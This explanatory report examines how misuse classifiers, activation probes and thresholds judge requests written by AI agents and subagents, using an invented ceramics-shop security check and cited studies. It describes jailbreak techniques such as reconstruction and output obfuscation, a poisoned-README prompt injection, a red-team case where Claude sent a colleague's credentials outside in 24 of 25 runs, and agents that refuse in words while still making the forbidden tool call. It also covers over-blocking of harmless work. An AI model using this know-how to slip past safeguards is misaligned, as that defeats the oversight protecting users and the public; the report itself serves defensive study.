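# Applying misuse safeguards to requests written by AI agents

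## What changes when an AI agent writes the request?

Misuse safeguards are measures AI companies use to try to stop people from using a model to cause harm, such as breaking into computer systems or developing a biological weapon. Most of them work on the text that goes into the model and the text that comes out. In a chat, the person writes most of the input. An AI agent, a model that works through a task over many steps with tools such as a command line or a browser, writes much of its input itself. It may also hand parts of the task to other agents, which follow instructions that no person wrote. Safeguards have to judge these requests too, often without the clues that a person's own message would contain.

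### The layers of misuse safeguards

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses several safeguards together because every mechanism fails sometimes. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this principle "defense in depth." A follow-up post lists four layers: safety training of the model, classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring.

Safety training includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. A safety classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that checks the exchange as it happens and steps in when a request or reply falls into a forbidden category. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released publicly in June 2026, has classifiers for cybersecurity and biology, among other areas. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that a block in Anthropic's own apps usually leads to fallback, in which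 a less capable Opus model answers instead and the user sees a notice.

Access controls limit who may use a model with fewer restrictions. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with safeguards lifted in some areas, and Anthropic launched it only for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. OpenAI similarly gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

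Offline monitoring reviews conversations after the model has replied. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping data for 30 days. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says this is because the most sophisticated misuse can run across many sessions and accounts, and a system that analyses each interaction separately and then discards it cannot connect them. The model now does some of this review itself. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude give a short safety assessment of each conversation right after responding. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement between two systems, so they would not include harm that both missed.

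Any of these layers can block a harmless request (a false positive) or let a harmful one through (a false negative). Developers can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Anthropic deliberately blocks a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through. For Fable 5, it made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

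Cautious safeguards can make a model less useful. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, reported that Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18 to 55.56 percent when the safeguards intervened. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of agent work, the model passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it answered itself and 17.6 percent of those in which the safeguards diverted responses to Opus 4.8. These are different tasks, so the gap is not a clean measure of the effect of diversion. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of such interventions.

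Pogorelec (2026) writes in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones. If Anthropic is right, a large share of the earlier blocks added very little safety. The 55% figure combines chat and agent products, so it does not show how much less often agents were blocked.

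False negatives are written about less often than false positives, but they could be much worse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A hacktivist, several criminals and a state espionage operator had each used Claude models to keep up campaigns against many victims. A year earlier, such campaigns would have taken many skilled operators. None of these cyber operations used Fable or Mythos.

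Even a minor safeguard failure can have serious consequences for the developer. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic said weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The US government nonetheless put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which are typical work for agents.

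### A security check of a web shop

In an invented example, a woman who sells ceramics online sends a coding agent a single message asking it to check her web shop for security problems. The harness, the software around the model, adds standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and some files from her project, then sends everything to the model as one request. A call consists of one such request and the model's reply.

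The model that receives her message acts as the orchestrator. It looks through the project folder, divides the job into four parts and starts a subagent for each:

- The checkout subagent reads the source code of the payment pages and looks for mistakes.
- The package subagent compares the shop's software packages with public lists of known flaws and updates the outdated ones.
- The login subagent tries out the login and password-reset pages on a test copy of the shop.
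- The log subagent searches the server's records for signs of earlier break-ins.

Each subagent works in a loop. The model outputs a request to open a file or run a command, and the harness carries it out and sends the result back to the model in a new call, together with what came before. Suppose the checkout subagent makes 9 calls, the package subagent 7, the login subagent 18, the log subagent 12 and the orchestrator 6, for a total of 52. All of these calls, with the tool uses and results in between, form one trajectory. At the end, the orchestrator reads four short reports and writes the shop owner a summary.

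Actual products work much like this. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* defines a subagent as an isolated instance of Claude that takes a task, does the work and returns only the result. It ordinarily does not see the person's conversation. It starts from a message in which the orchestrator summarizes the task, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. The right-hand column below shows what such a message might look like for the login subagent. Both texts are invented.

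| The shop owner's request to the orchestrator | The orchestrator's instruction to the login subagent |
| --- | --- |
| "I run a small ceramics shop online and I'd like to be sure it's safe before the holiday rush. The code is in this folder, and my developer has put a test copy on our staging server. Can you check it for security problems and fix what you find? Please leave the live site alone." | "Test authentication on the staging server, port 8080. Try to reach the admin area without valid credentials. Check login and password reset for injection, predictable tokens and missing rate limits. For each weakness, record the exact request that triggers it and the server's response. Do not edit files. Return a ranked list of findings." |

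The instruction is a perfectly good work order, and an engineer might write the same to a colleague. But it no longer includes the owner's statement that the shop is hers, her reason for asking, or her wish to have the holes repaired. Without these details, it could be a step in a burglary.

The difference matters because different rules apply to different parts of the job. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity work into four categories: prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use, where "dual use" means useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. Installing patches and analysing logs are benign, which covers the package subagent and the log subagent. The checkout subagent is probably fine too, as long as it looks for flaws that other tools could find. Penetration testing, which means attacking a system to find its weak points, is high-risk dual use, and so is getting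 around a login. Fable 5's classifiers should block both. An honest person's ordinary request has therefore produced some tasks that are allowed and others that should be blocked.

Anthropic says a legitimate penetration test differs from a break-in in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". The orchestrator left out both facts. Including them might not have helped with Fable 5, because anyone can claim to own a shop, and Anthropic intends to block such work until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows to be trustworthy. Leaving them out matters more where a safeguard takes context into account, as a model can when it decides for itself whether to refuse, or a human reviewer can when looking at a flagged conversation.

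### How an agent's request differs from a person's

The shop owner's message is about sixty words long. A call from one of her subagents is far longer, and much of it is standing text. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a subagent ordinarily starts with its own standing instructions, the delegation message, the project's instruction files, a snapshot of the project's version history and the full text of any "skills" (prepared guides for particular kinds of work) that its configuration names. Two built-in research subagents skip the project's instruction files and the snapshot. The subagent also receives descriptions of its tools. Every call includes all this text, whatever the call is about, and the text can include a single suspicious phrase from a project file.

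A person's reason for asking can get lost on the way to a subagent. According to Anthropic's guide for developers, an orchestrator passes a subagent only the text of its instruction, unless the subagent is a "fork", which copies the whole conversation. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026), which studies agents that receive a hazardous task and may delegate it, distinguishes instructions that preserve the harmful intent from those that remove or rewrite it, and labels the latter safe delegation. This labelling suits a study of what agents pass on, but it is awkward for a safeguard, because rewriting can also remove an innocent purpose that would have cleared the request. A malicious person can also hide the purpose deliberately by dividing a task so that no part shows the harm of the whole.

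An agent's request can also contain text that neither the person nor the agent wrote. The log subagent will read thousands of lines of server records, and the records of any public website are likely to include attack attempts by strangers. Once the subagent opens the file, the attack strings become part of its next call. Anthropic warns users of Fable 5 that its checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and memory, so content they never typed can trigger a block. Worse, an attacker can plant instructions in a document in the hope that an agent will follow them, which is known as prompt injection. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives the example of a poisoned README file, the introductory page of a software project.

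Agents also make more calls. Every subagent makes its own requests and may start further subagents, so one prompt can lead to many layers of agents. For larger jobs, Anthropic offers a tool that coordinates dozens to hundreds of agents. Because the classifiers run on every request, they have 52 chances to make a mistake on the web shop, compared with one on a question in a chat window.

Finally, hardly anyone is reading the exchange. A subagent sends only its final message back to the orchestrator, and subagents in Claude Code run in the background by default. Some harnesses ask the person for permission before a risky step, but Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of these prompts and paid less attention to each one the more they saw. In a chat, someone who gets an unexpected refusal notices it at once and can explain what they meant, but the shop owner may be making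 dinner when a safeguard stops her login subagent.

### Three cases

It helps to distinguish what people intend from how their agents' text looks. In the simplest case, the user and the agent are both harmless, and the text looks harmless too. An example is the shop owner's package subagent, which looks up version numbers and installs updates.

In another case, a malicious user directs the agent. In most of the cyber operations described in Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse, AI directly carried out or coordinated the work. Several agents handled reconnaissance, intrusion and data theft, while people chose the targets and reviewed the results. Anthropic selected these operations because they were notable or new, so they may not be representative of misuse in general.

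The login subagent is an example of the remaining case, in which an agent writes suspicious-looking text although nobody intends any harm. It is correctly doing what the shop owner wants. This differs from what Anthropic calls model misbehavior, where an agent takes a harmful action that no one asked for.

A person who gives an agent a harmful prompt may not mean any harm. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher playing an attacker wrote a prompt that looked like routine setup work and tricked a colleague into giving it to Claude Code. The prompt included an instruction to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that a classifier had nothing anomalous to catch, because the instruction came from the user, and that only limits on what the agent could access would have stopped the transfer.

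It is hardest to distinguish a malicious user from an innocent agent whose request sounds alarming. A thief who had found someone else's test server could use an orchestrator on it, and the instruction to the login subagent might be identical to the shop owner's.

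## How does a safety classifier process an agent's request?

A safety classifier scores a call based on its text and, in some designs, on the internal computations of the model processing that text. A high enough score stops the call. The classifier cannot find out who owns the server that the login subagent is testing.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a two-stage cybersecurity safeguard for Fable 5. The first stage is a probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes at each layer as it processes text. The probe screens all traffic and passes anything it flags to the second stage, a separate language model that Anthropic trained to classify conversations. The results from both stages together determine whether the safeguard blocks the conversation.

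### From activations to a score

The design follows constitutional classifiers, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2025 and has since rebuilt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the current version in enough detail to trace how it processes a call. The system in that paper guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic has not published the equivalent settings for Fable 5, so the numbers below illustrate the method and may not match Fable's.

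A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, the probe multiplies every activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

$$z_t = w \cdot a_t + b$$

Here $a_t$ is the activations at token $t$, and $w$ and $b are the numbers learned in training. A standard function converts the score $z_t$ into a probability of harm, so that a score of zero means 50%. One odd token can produce a high score by accident, so the system smooths the scores. In training it averages them over 16 tokens, and in use it keeps a running average that gives recent tokens the most weight. The single word "injection" in the login subagent's instructions should therefore matter less than a whole passage about getting past a login.

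The probe adds almost no computation because the model computes the activations anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, for one open model, a probe on all layers takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The saving is especially useful with agents because their calls are long and a separate classifier has to process all that text again, although storing the results for text it has already processed reduces the extra computation.

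If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to the second stage, a version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 that Anthropic fine-tuned for this job. The final score combines both:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55 \cdot z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45 \cdot z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose a call from the login subagent gets a fairly high score of 2.0 on the probe and a low score of −3.0 on the second classifier. The combined score is −0.25, or a 44% probability of harm. Combining the two classifiers works better than using either alone, probably because they tend to make different mistakes. In a month-long trial, the probe escalated about 5.5% of real traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

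### Training from written rules

The "constitution" in the name is a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. In an example from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, which include nerve agents. Anthropic uses the list to generate artificial examples of allowed and forbidden exchanges, then trains the classifier on them. If the policy changes, Anthropic can edit the list and generate new examples.

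To train Fable 5's cyber classifiers, Anthropic started with exchanges that broke the rules and modified them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most (jailbreaks are prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Automated attackers then generated more attacks to train on. Anthropic also weighted the data toward longer agentic tasks, reasoning that these make widespread abuse possible. This should help the classifiers recognize attacks that unfold over many steps. It could also make them more likely to flag long, harmless runs that use the same tools, but Anthropic has not said how strong the weighting is or compared results with and without it.

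Anthropic's description of the cyber training does not mention a constitution. The nearest public equivalent is Anthropic's published list of permitted and forbidden uses, which has four categories. Some of its distinctions are narrow. It classes analysing logs and reverse-engineering malware to understand it as benign, but prohibits tampering with logs and debugging malware. An agent investigating a break-in could come close to both prohibited uses within a few calls.

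Another rule depends on facts outside the call. Fable 5 should not find vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss. To apply it to the checkout subagent, a classifier would have to estimate how hard a flaw in the shop's code is to find, perhaps before the subagent has found it.

Training the probe on long exchanges is also difficult because each example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to produce a score while the reply is still being written. If two agent runs share ten harmless steps and then one turns into a theft, ordinary training would push the probe toward a score of 50% on the shared steps, since half the examples containing them are labeled "harmful". Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving the most weight in training to the places where the probe's score is highest. The probe can then rate the shared steps as harmless and raise its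 score when the theft begins. This method also heavily penalizes a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange, which suits a system where one flag cuts off everything that follows.

### Input, output and exchange

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced the first version, which used one classifier for the input and another for the output. The output classifier did not have access to the prompt. Later testing revealed two kinds of attack on this design. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker splits a harmful question into fragments, for instance by scattering them among the functions of a computer program, and tells the model to reassemble the question and answer it. In an output obfuscation attack, the attacker has the model disguise its reply. For example, some attackers got the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", which looks harmless to a classifier that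 has only the reply.

An exchange classifier judges the prompt and the model's response together. It scores the prompt first, then scores the response in batches of tokens as the model writes it, with the prompt as context. Cunningham and colleagues' testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older pair of classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, which is less than half the rate.

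The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers, which is why the lightweight first stage matters. The 2025 system added 23.7% to the compute used by the model it guarded. Anthropic puts the added compute at roughly 1% when a probe runs first.

An agent's output is often a request to use a tool. When the login subagent writes a command to test the password-reset page, an exchange classifier can judge that command as output, in light of the subagent's instructions. The harness runs the command unless something stops it. Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* explains that a refusal can come before any output or partway through, and that developers should discard an unfinished reply. A block can therefore prevent the current command from running, but it comes too late to stop commands from earlier calls.

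### Which parts of a call count

A call contains much more than the latest message, and Anthropic's checks on Fable 5 cover everything the model reads. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the checks also cover everything read by Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 on every user request.

The evidence is less direct for some parts of the call. Anthropic's guide to refusals warns that the wording behind a block may be in the standing instructions, a skill or a tool description, but only for one category, requests for the model to reproduce its internal reasoning. For earlier turns, Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* tells developers to remove or rephrase the turn that caused a refusal, or clear the history, because otherwise refusals continue.

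| Part of an agent's call | What Anthropic has disclosed |
| --- | --- |
| Latest message or instruction | The classifiers check it. |
| Files, web search results, memory and content from connected services | The classifiers check these even if the user never typed or opened them. |
| Standing instructions, skills and tool descriptions | The general rule covers them. Anthropic specifically confirms it for requests to reproduce the model's reasoning. |
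| Earlier turns | They can keep causing refusals until the developer changes or removes them. |
| The model's reply | The classifiers check it as the model writes. Anthropic does not discuss tool requests separately. |
| The model's private reasoning | Anthropic does not say whether the classifiers check it. |

Anthropic also does not say whether a sentence in a file counts as much as the same sentence in an instruction. This matters for the log subagent, whose calls contain attack strings that it is only supposed to read. It is unclear whether the second-stage classifier receives all or only part of a very long call.

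The login subagent's eighteenth call contains a record of the previous seventeen, and the classifier takes those earlier turns into account. It might pass the first eleven calls and block the twelfth, even if the new step is trivial, because the text as a whole has started to look like a break-in. Tests of Fable 5 are consistent with this. On ExploitBench, in which a model tries to build attacks on the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, the safeguards flagged nearly every run, but only after 27 turns on average. The outside testers 10a Labs similarly told Anthropic that the classifiers responded to risky keywords and also to a broader pattern once enough pieces appeared together. An agent may therefore do a good deal of work before the classifier blocks it.

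Long calls are also difficult because a probe produces a score for every token and has to reduce them all to one decision. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied this at Google DeepMind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, using prompts of up to about a million tokens. They placed a request for a cyberattack before, after or among large amounts of program code. A probe that averaged its scores over the whole text missed 99% of these attacks because the harmless code diluted the signal. One of the probes that used the highest scores instead missed none, but it flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The probe the researchers chose averaged its scores over windows of ten tokens and used the highest average. It missed about 3% of the attacks and flagged about 1% of the harmless prompts.

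Anthropic's running average also keeps a short harmful passage from being diluted by the rest of a long text. But Cunningham and colleagues cut the exchanges in their main probe comparison to at most 20,000 tokens, and a coding agent's exchange can exceed that after the agent reads a few large files.

### The threshold and the safety margin

The threshold is the score above which the system acts. In a two-stage system, each stage has its own. For an earlier two-stage version, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal testing. They set the second so that the classifier, used alone, would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. Such conversations don't represent agents' work well, so a classifier that flags 0.1% of them could flag a much larger share of calls from agents that routinely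 run commands and read server logs.

Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold with a formula that weights each type of error: 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic counts as much as ten extra points of missed attacks, which the researchers justify by the rarity of real attacks. Because false alarms on harmless security questions have such a low weight, more of the errors fall on people who do honest security work.

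The developer creates a safety margin by setting the threshold lower than it would if it wanted to block only requests that are probably harmful. A threshold of 50% would allow the login subagent's call, which has a 44% probability of harm, but a threshold of 30% would block it. The margin overlaps considerably with low-risk dual use, one of Anthropic's four categories, which includes scanning public systems and finding flaws that existing tools can find. Anthropic expects to allow many such requests but says it still blocks "a large fraction" of them. The classifier could therefore block the checkout subagent from doing something Anthropic would prefer to allow.

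A wide margin also makes some jailbreaks less useful. A jailbreak that lowers a request's score only slightly will get requests in the margin past the classifier, but most of those are harmless, and the clearly harmful requests remain blocked. Anthropic considers the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June 2026, including the one from Amazon, to be minor in this way.

Anthropic chose coverage over precision to launch Fable 5 sooner, and it promised to improve precision afterwards. The early settings were sometimes far too strict. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model the day after launch, though it soon got a normal answer. A later update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology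 safeguards*. Any figure for how often the safeguards stop an agent therefore applies only to the settings in place when it was measured.

### A million calls

An invented example shows how the two stages and their thresholds interact. Suppose agents make a million calls, of which 1,000 are harmful. If the probe costs a hundredth of a cent per call and the second-stage classifier costs one cent, running the second classifier on every call would cost $10,000.

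If a probe screens the calls first and flags 2% of them, only 20,000 go to the second-stage classifier. The probe costs $100 and the classifier costs $200, for a total of $300. If the flagged calls include 950 of the harmful calls and 19,050 harmless ones, the classifier then blocks 900 of those harmful calls and 381 (2%) of the harmless ones. The table compares this setup with two ways of catching more harm.

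| Setting | Calls sent to second stage | Harmful calls blocked | Harmful calls missed | Harmless calls blocked | Cost |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Starting point | 20,000 | 900 | 100 | 381 | $300 |
| Lower second threshold (wider safety margin) | 20,000 | 930 | 70 | 1,905 | $300 |
| Lower first threshold, original second threshold | 50,000 | 938 | 62 | 980 | $600 |

At the starting point, the system blocks fewer than one harmless call in 2,000. Yet three in ten of its blocks are mistakes, because harmless calls are much more common than harmful ones. Of the 100 harmful calls that the system misses, half are missed by the probe. The second stage never receives those calls, so changing its threshold can't catch them.

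The wider safety margin catches 30 more harmful calls and blocks 1,524 more harmless ones, or about 50 for each extra catch. It would still score better under Google's weighting of missed attacks and false positives, though someone whose agent is wrongly blocked might weigh them differently. The miss rate falls by 3 percentage points, while the false-positive rate rises by about 0.15 points, which counts the same as 1.5 points of missed attacks.

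In the last row, the probe flags 5% of calls, including 990 of the harmful ones, and the second stage makes errors at the same rates as before. Here, sending more calls to the second classifier works better than widening the margin, though it might not if that classifier were less accurate. Either way, a probe can be useful even if it is often wrong, because most of its false alarms cost the developer a cent each and never reach the user.

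### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI also uses two tiers, at least for biology. Cunningham and colleagues quote its 2025 system card for GPT-5, which describes the first tier as "a fast, topical classifier model" that determines whether content is about biology. If it is, the content goes to a more expensive classifier. Anthropic's first stage is meant to detect attempts to get around the safeguards, a narrower target than a whole subject. If an agent spends the day on ordinary laboratory data, a topic filter might send nearly all of its calls to the second tier, which would then have to pick out the harmful ones. The quoted description does not specify which parts of an agent's call count as content. OpenAI expected the safeguards on its newer Astra model "to create more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch, according to a blog post by Kelly of the software vendor Waxell.

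Google's published design lets the probe flag a prompt by itself, whereas Anthropic's probe can clear a call by itself but needs the second classifier to block one. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds on the probe's score. The system allows prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper one. It sends only the prompts in between to a Gemini model, which classifies them according to written instructions and has no special training for the task. This combination made fewer weighted errors than the probe or the Gemini model alone while sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini, though the margins of error were wide.

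The Google study covers only inputs and did not test whether a monitor could flag an agent's run partway through. An input monitor would still catch some of an agent's actions, since each command and its result appear in the input to the next call, but only after the harness has run the command. Google has used the findings to deploy probes against cyber misuse in Gemini products, but the study does not include the deployed thresholds or specify which parts of an agent's call those probes cover.

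## How accurate are safety classifiers on agent work?

In public tests on agents' transcripts, most classifiers either miss much of the harm or flag much of the harmless work. Anthropic's production safeguards have performed far better under attack, although testers sometimes got past them. But attack tests don't measure how often a safeguard stops an honest person's agent, and any error rate depends on whether it is calculated per call, session or finished task.

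### Why training on chats may not carry over

A classifier learns the cues that separate harmful examples from harmless ones in its training data. In a chat, the cue is often an openly stated goal, such as getting into another person's email. On agent work, a classifier that relies on cues from chats can miss a short, harmful command because its wording is neutral, or flag a harmless server log because it is full of attack strings. Researchers call this kind of mismatch between training data and use a distribution shift.

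Most public evidence comes from guard models, small safety classifiers that anyone can download and run alongside another model. Llama Guard, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard each classify a prompt or a response, according to *Agent Safety From Within* (2026). The first Llama Guard was trained on 13,997 examples, partly from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations with an AI assistant. Qwen3Guard was trained on 1.19 million examples of its developer's own data. *TRACE* (2026) lists these figures but does not break down the Qwen3Guard data, which may include some agent work.

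Agents' transcripts also don't fit the format guard models are built for. *RePolicy* (2026) put the whole transcript into a single user message when testing Llama Guard 4. For one version of Qwen3Guard, it entered the request as the user's message and everything the agent did as the assistant's reply. A guard model's score on agent work therefore depends partly on how the researchers formatted the transcript.

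*Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026) describes an entry in a contest on judging whether traces of models' work were safe, and illustrates how much a classifier's performance can drop on data unlike its training data. One trained classifier had an F1 score of 0.834 on examples resembling its training data but only 0.448 on the contest's test set. (F1 combines the share of harmful cases caught with the share of flags that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) A simple rule that called a trace safe if the query was harmless or the model had refused did better, at 0.640.

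A classifier that has learned from chats to treat a refusal as a sign of safety could fail badly with agents, because an agent can refuse in words and act anyway. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested models with jailbreaks. When the standing instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in its text 266 times, and in 211 of those cases it also made the forbidden tool call. The study didn't test classifiers, but one that relied on refusals might label all 211 cases safe.

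The best evidence for a shift would come from giving a classifier two versions of each request, one written by a person and one by an agent, and comparing both error rates at the same threshold. None of the studies cited here does this. The test would also have to separate two causes of error. An orchestrator's instruction may look unfamiliar to the classifier, which more training on agent work could fix. The instruction may also leave out the person's purpose, as happened with the shop owner's login subagent, and even a perfect classifier would lack that information. Researchers could separate these causes by adding a third version that keeps the person's full explanation but puts it in an agent's format.

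### Guard models on agents' transcripts

In *TraceSafe*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 general models and 7 specialized guardrails on more than 1,000 traces of tool use. To make each unsafe trace, they took a run in which an agent had completed a harmless task, altered it to introduce one of twelve kinds of risk, and cut it off at that point. Each model or guardrail then had to decide whether the trace was safe. There were about 90 traces for each kind of risk, plus a similar number of unaltered ones.

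The specialized open guard models rarely flagged anything. Llama Guard 3 caught about 14% of the altered traces, averaged over the twelve kinds of risk. It caught every trace of one kind, about a third of another, and fewer than 7% of each of the other ten. Most general models flagged nearly everything, including harmless traces.

The low catch rates matter less for misuse than they seem, because many of the twelve risks are faults in the agent's work that a misuse classifier isn't meant to flag, such as calling an outdated payment tool or inventing a missing value. The false positives are more informative, but there were so few harmless traces that the 1% and 2% in the table below amount to one or two traces each.

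*ToolSafe* (2026) comes closer to misuse. It had models judge individual steps, some of them from runs on AgentHarm, a 2024 set of harmful tasks for agents. It reports accuracy, F1 and the share of harmful steps caught, which together determine the false-positive rate:

$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{R\,p}{1-p}\left(\frac{1}{P}-1\right)$$

Here $R$ is the share of harmful steps caught, $P$ is the share of flags that are correct, and $p$ is the share of all steps that are harmful. For GPT-4o on the AgentHarm runs, $R$ is 63%, $P$ is 65% and $p$ is 29%, which gives a false-positive rate of 14%. The same calculation produces the other ToolSafe figures below, all from a lenient setting that treats borderline verdicts as safe.

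| Test | Model | Harmful cases caught | Harmless cases flagged |
| --- | --- | ---: | ---: |
| TraceSafe, whole traces | Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 14% | 2% |
| TraceSafe, whole traces | Qwen3Guard (8B) | 4% | 1% |
| TraceSafe, whole traces | Google Cloud's guardrail | 91% | 80% |
| TraceSafe, whole traces | GPT-5 mini | 92% | 83% |
| TraceSafe, whole traces | Qwen3-14B, asked "safe or unsafe" | 88% | 86% |
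| TraceSafe, whole traces | Qwen3-14B, asked for the kind of risk | 83% | 16% |
| ToolSafe, steps from AgentHarm | GPT-4o | 63% | 14% |
| ToolSafe, steps from AgentHarm | Qwen3-8B | 37% | 7% |
| ToolSafe, steps from AgentHarm | TS-Guard | 78% | 40% |
| ToolSafe, steps from Agent Security Bench | TS-Guard | 78% | 6% |
| ToolSafe, steps from AgentDojo | TS-Guard | 53% | 1% |

The two Qwen3-14B rows show the same model on the same benchmark with different prompts. When the prompt asked it to assign each trace to a broad class of risk or call it harmless, its false-positive rate fell from 86% to 16%, and it still named the right class for 83% of the altered traces. A vague question like "is this unsafe?" apparently leads models to flag anything unusual, so the prompt may be partly responsible for a high false-positive rate.

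TS-Guard, a classifier trained in ToolSafe specifically to judge tool calls, caught 78% of harmful steps on two of the test sets. It wrongly flagged 6% of harmless steps on one and 40% on the other. Even for a classifier trained on tool calls, a false-positive rate measured on one kind of agent work can be far off for another.

A newer model shows a similar gap. In *StepGuard* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged 94% of steps correctly in the set built from AgentDojo, but only 69% in the set built from AgentHarm. AgentDojo tests resistance to prompt injection, so a harmful step usually conflicts with what the user asked for. In AgentHarm, the user asks for harm, so the harmful steps match the request. That probably makes misuse harder to detect than a hijacked agent. Good results on prompt injection shouldn't count as evidence that a guard can detect misuse.

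Chen and colleagues also found that a guard's performance on their traces correlated strongly with its ability to handle structured data (a correlation of 0.79) and hardly at all with its resistance to ordinary jailbreaks. This supports the idea of a shift, since some guards seem to fail because they cannot follow a tool call, however well they recognize harm. Longer traces did not reduce accuracy, and detection improved at later steps.

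TraceSafe's altered traces are tidier than real attacks. *ASEval* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2026) instead ran 2,254 test cases on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, using eleven models. In a preliminary test of defenses, existing guard models offered only limited protection. Much of this work, too, concerns outsiders who take over a user's agent.

There is even less evidence on messages between agents. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a collection of safe and unsafe traces from multi-agent systems, but sorts them by failures such as faulty reasoning, wasted resources and acting without approval. None of the studies cited here tests a guard on an isolated instruction from an orchestrator to a subagent. The closest evidence comes from research on dividing harmful tasks, in which guard models judge isolated subtasks.

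### Claude's own refusals in agent work

Companies publish less about their production classifiers than academics do about guard models, and some figures that look relevant measure something else. For the system card of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, Anthropic tested how Mythos 5 handles cyber requests in Claude Code without classifiers, so the results describe the model's own judgment. Anthropic ran 61 malicious prompts, such as requests for malware, and 61 permitted prompts that were benign or dual use, ten times each. Mythos 5 refused 90.25% of the malicious requests and carried out 99.64% of the permitted ones.

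Some of the permitted prompts asked for websites to be tested for vulnerabilities, which is close to what the login subagent does for the ceramics shop. Mythos 5 almost never refused such work. Fable 5 has the same underlying model, so if it stops the login subagent, the classifier is more likely to be the cause than the model.

Anthropic published newer figures in July 2026 with Claude Opus 5, which refused 89.00% of the malicious requests and carried out 99.82% of the permitted ones. Differences of a few points may mean little, though. Between the June and July results, Opus 4.8's refusal rate for malicious requests fell from 95.24% to 89.42%, and the share of permitted requests it carried out rose from 94.84% to 99.82%. Both changes are larger than the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic attributes such changes to updates to the evaluation.

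Mythos 5 did better on single harmful prompts outside any agent product, responding harmlessly to about 97% of them. When it had tools for operating a computer, it refused about 86% of malicious tasks. One would expect this pattern if safety training on conversations carried over imperfectly to agent work, but the evidence is weak because the three tests cover different kinds of harm and may differ in difficulty.

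### Attacks on Fable 5's safeguards

Tests of the safeguards themselves mostly measured how hard they are to defeat. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, attacked the launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Within a few hours, its testers had developed a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive cyber work. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several malicious steps as an agent, but could not reliably get it to complete a long task.

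These were interim results from a short testing period, and the institute was still working on its attack when Fable 5 came out. It also had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks, so it warned against using the time taken to compare Fable 5's robustness with that of other models. The extra difficulty of long tasks fits the way the classifiers work, since an attacker has to get past them at every step.

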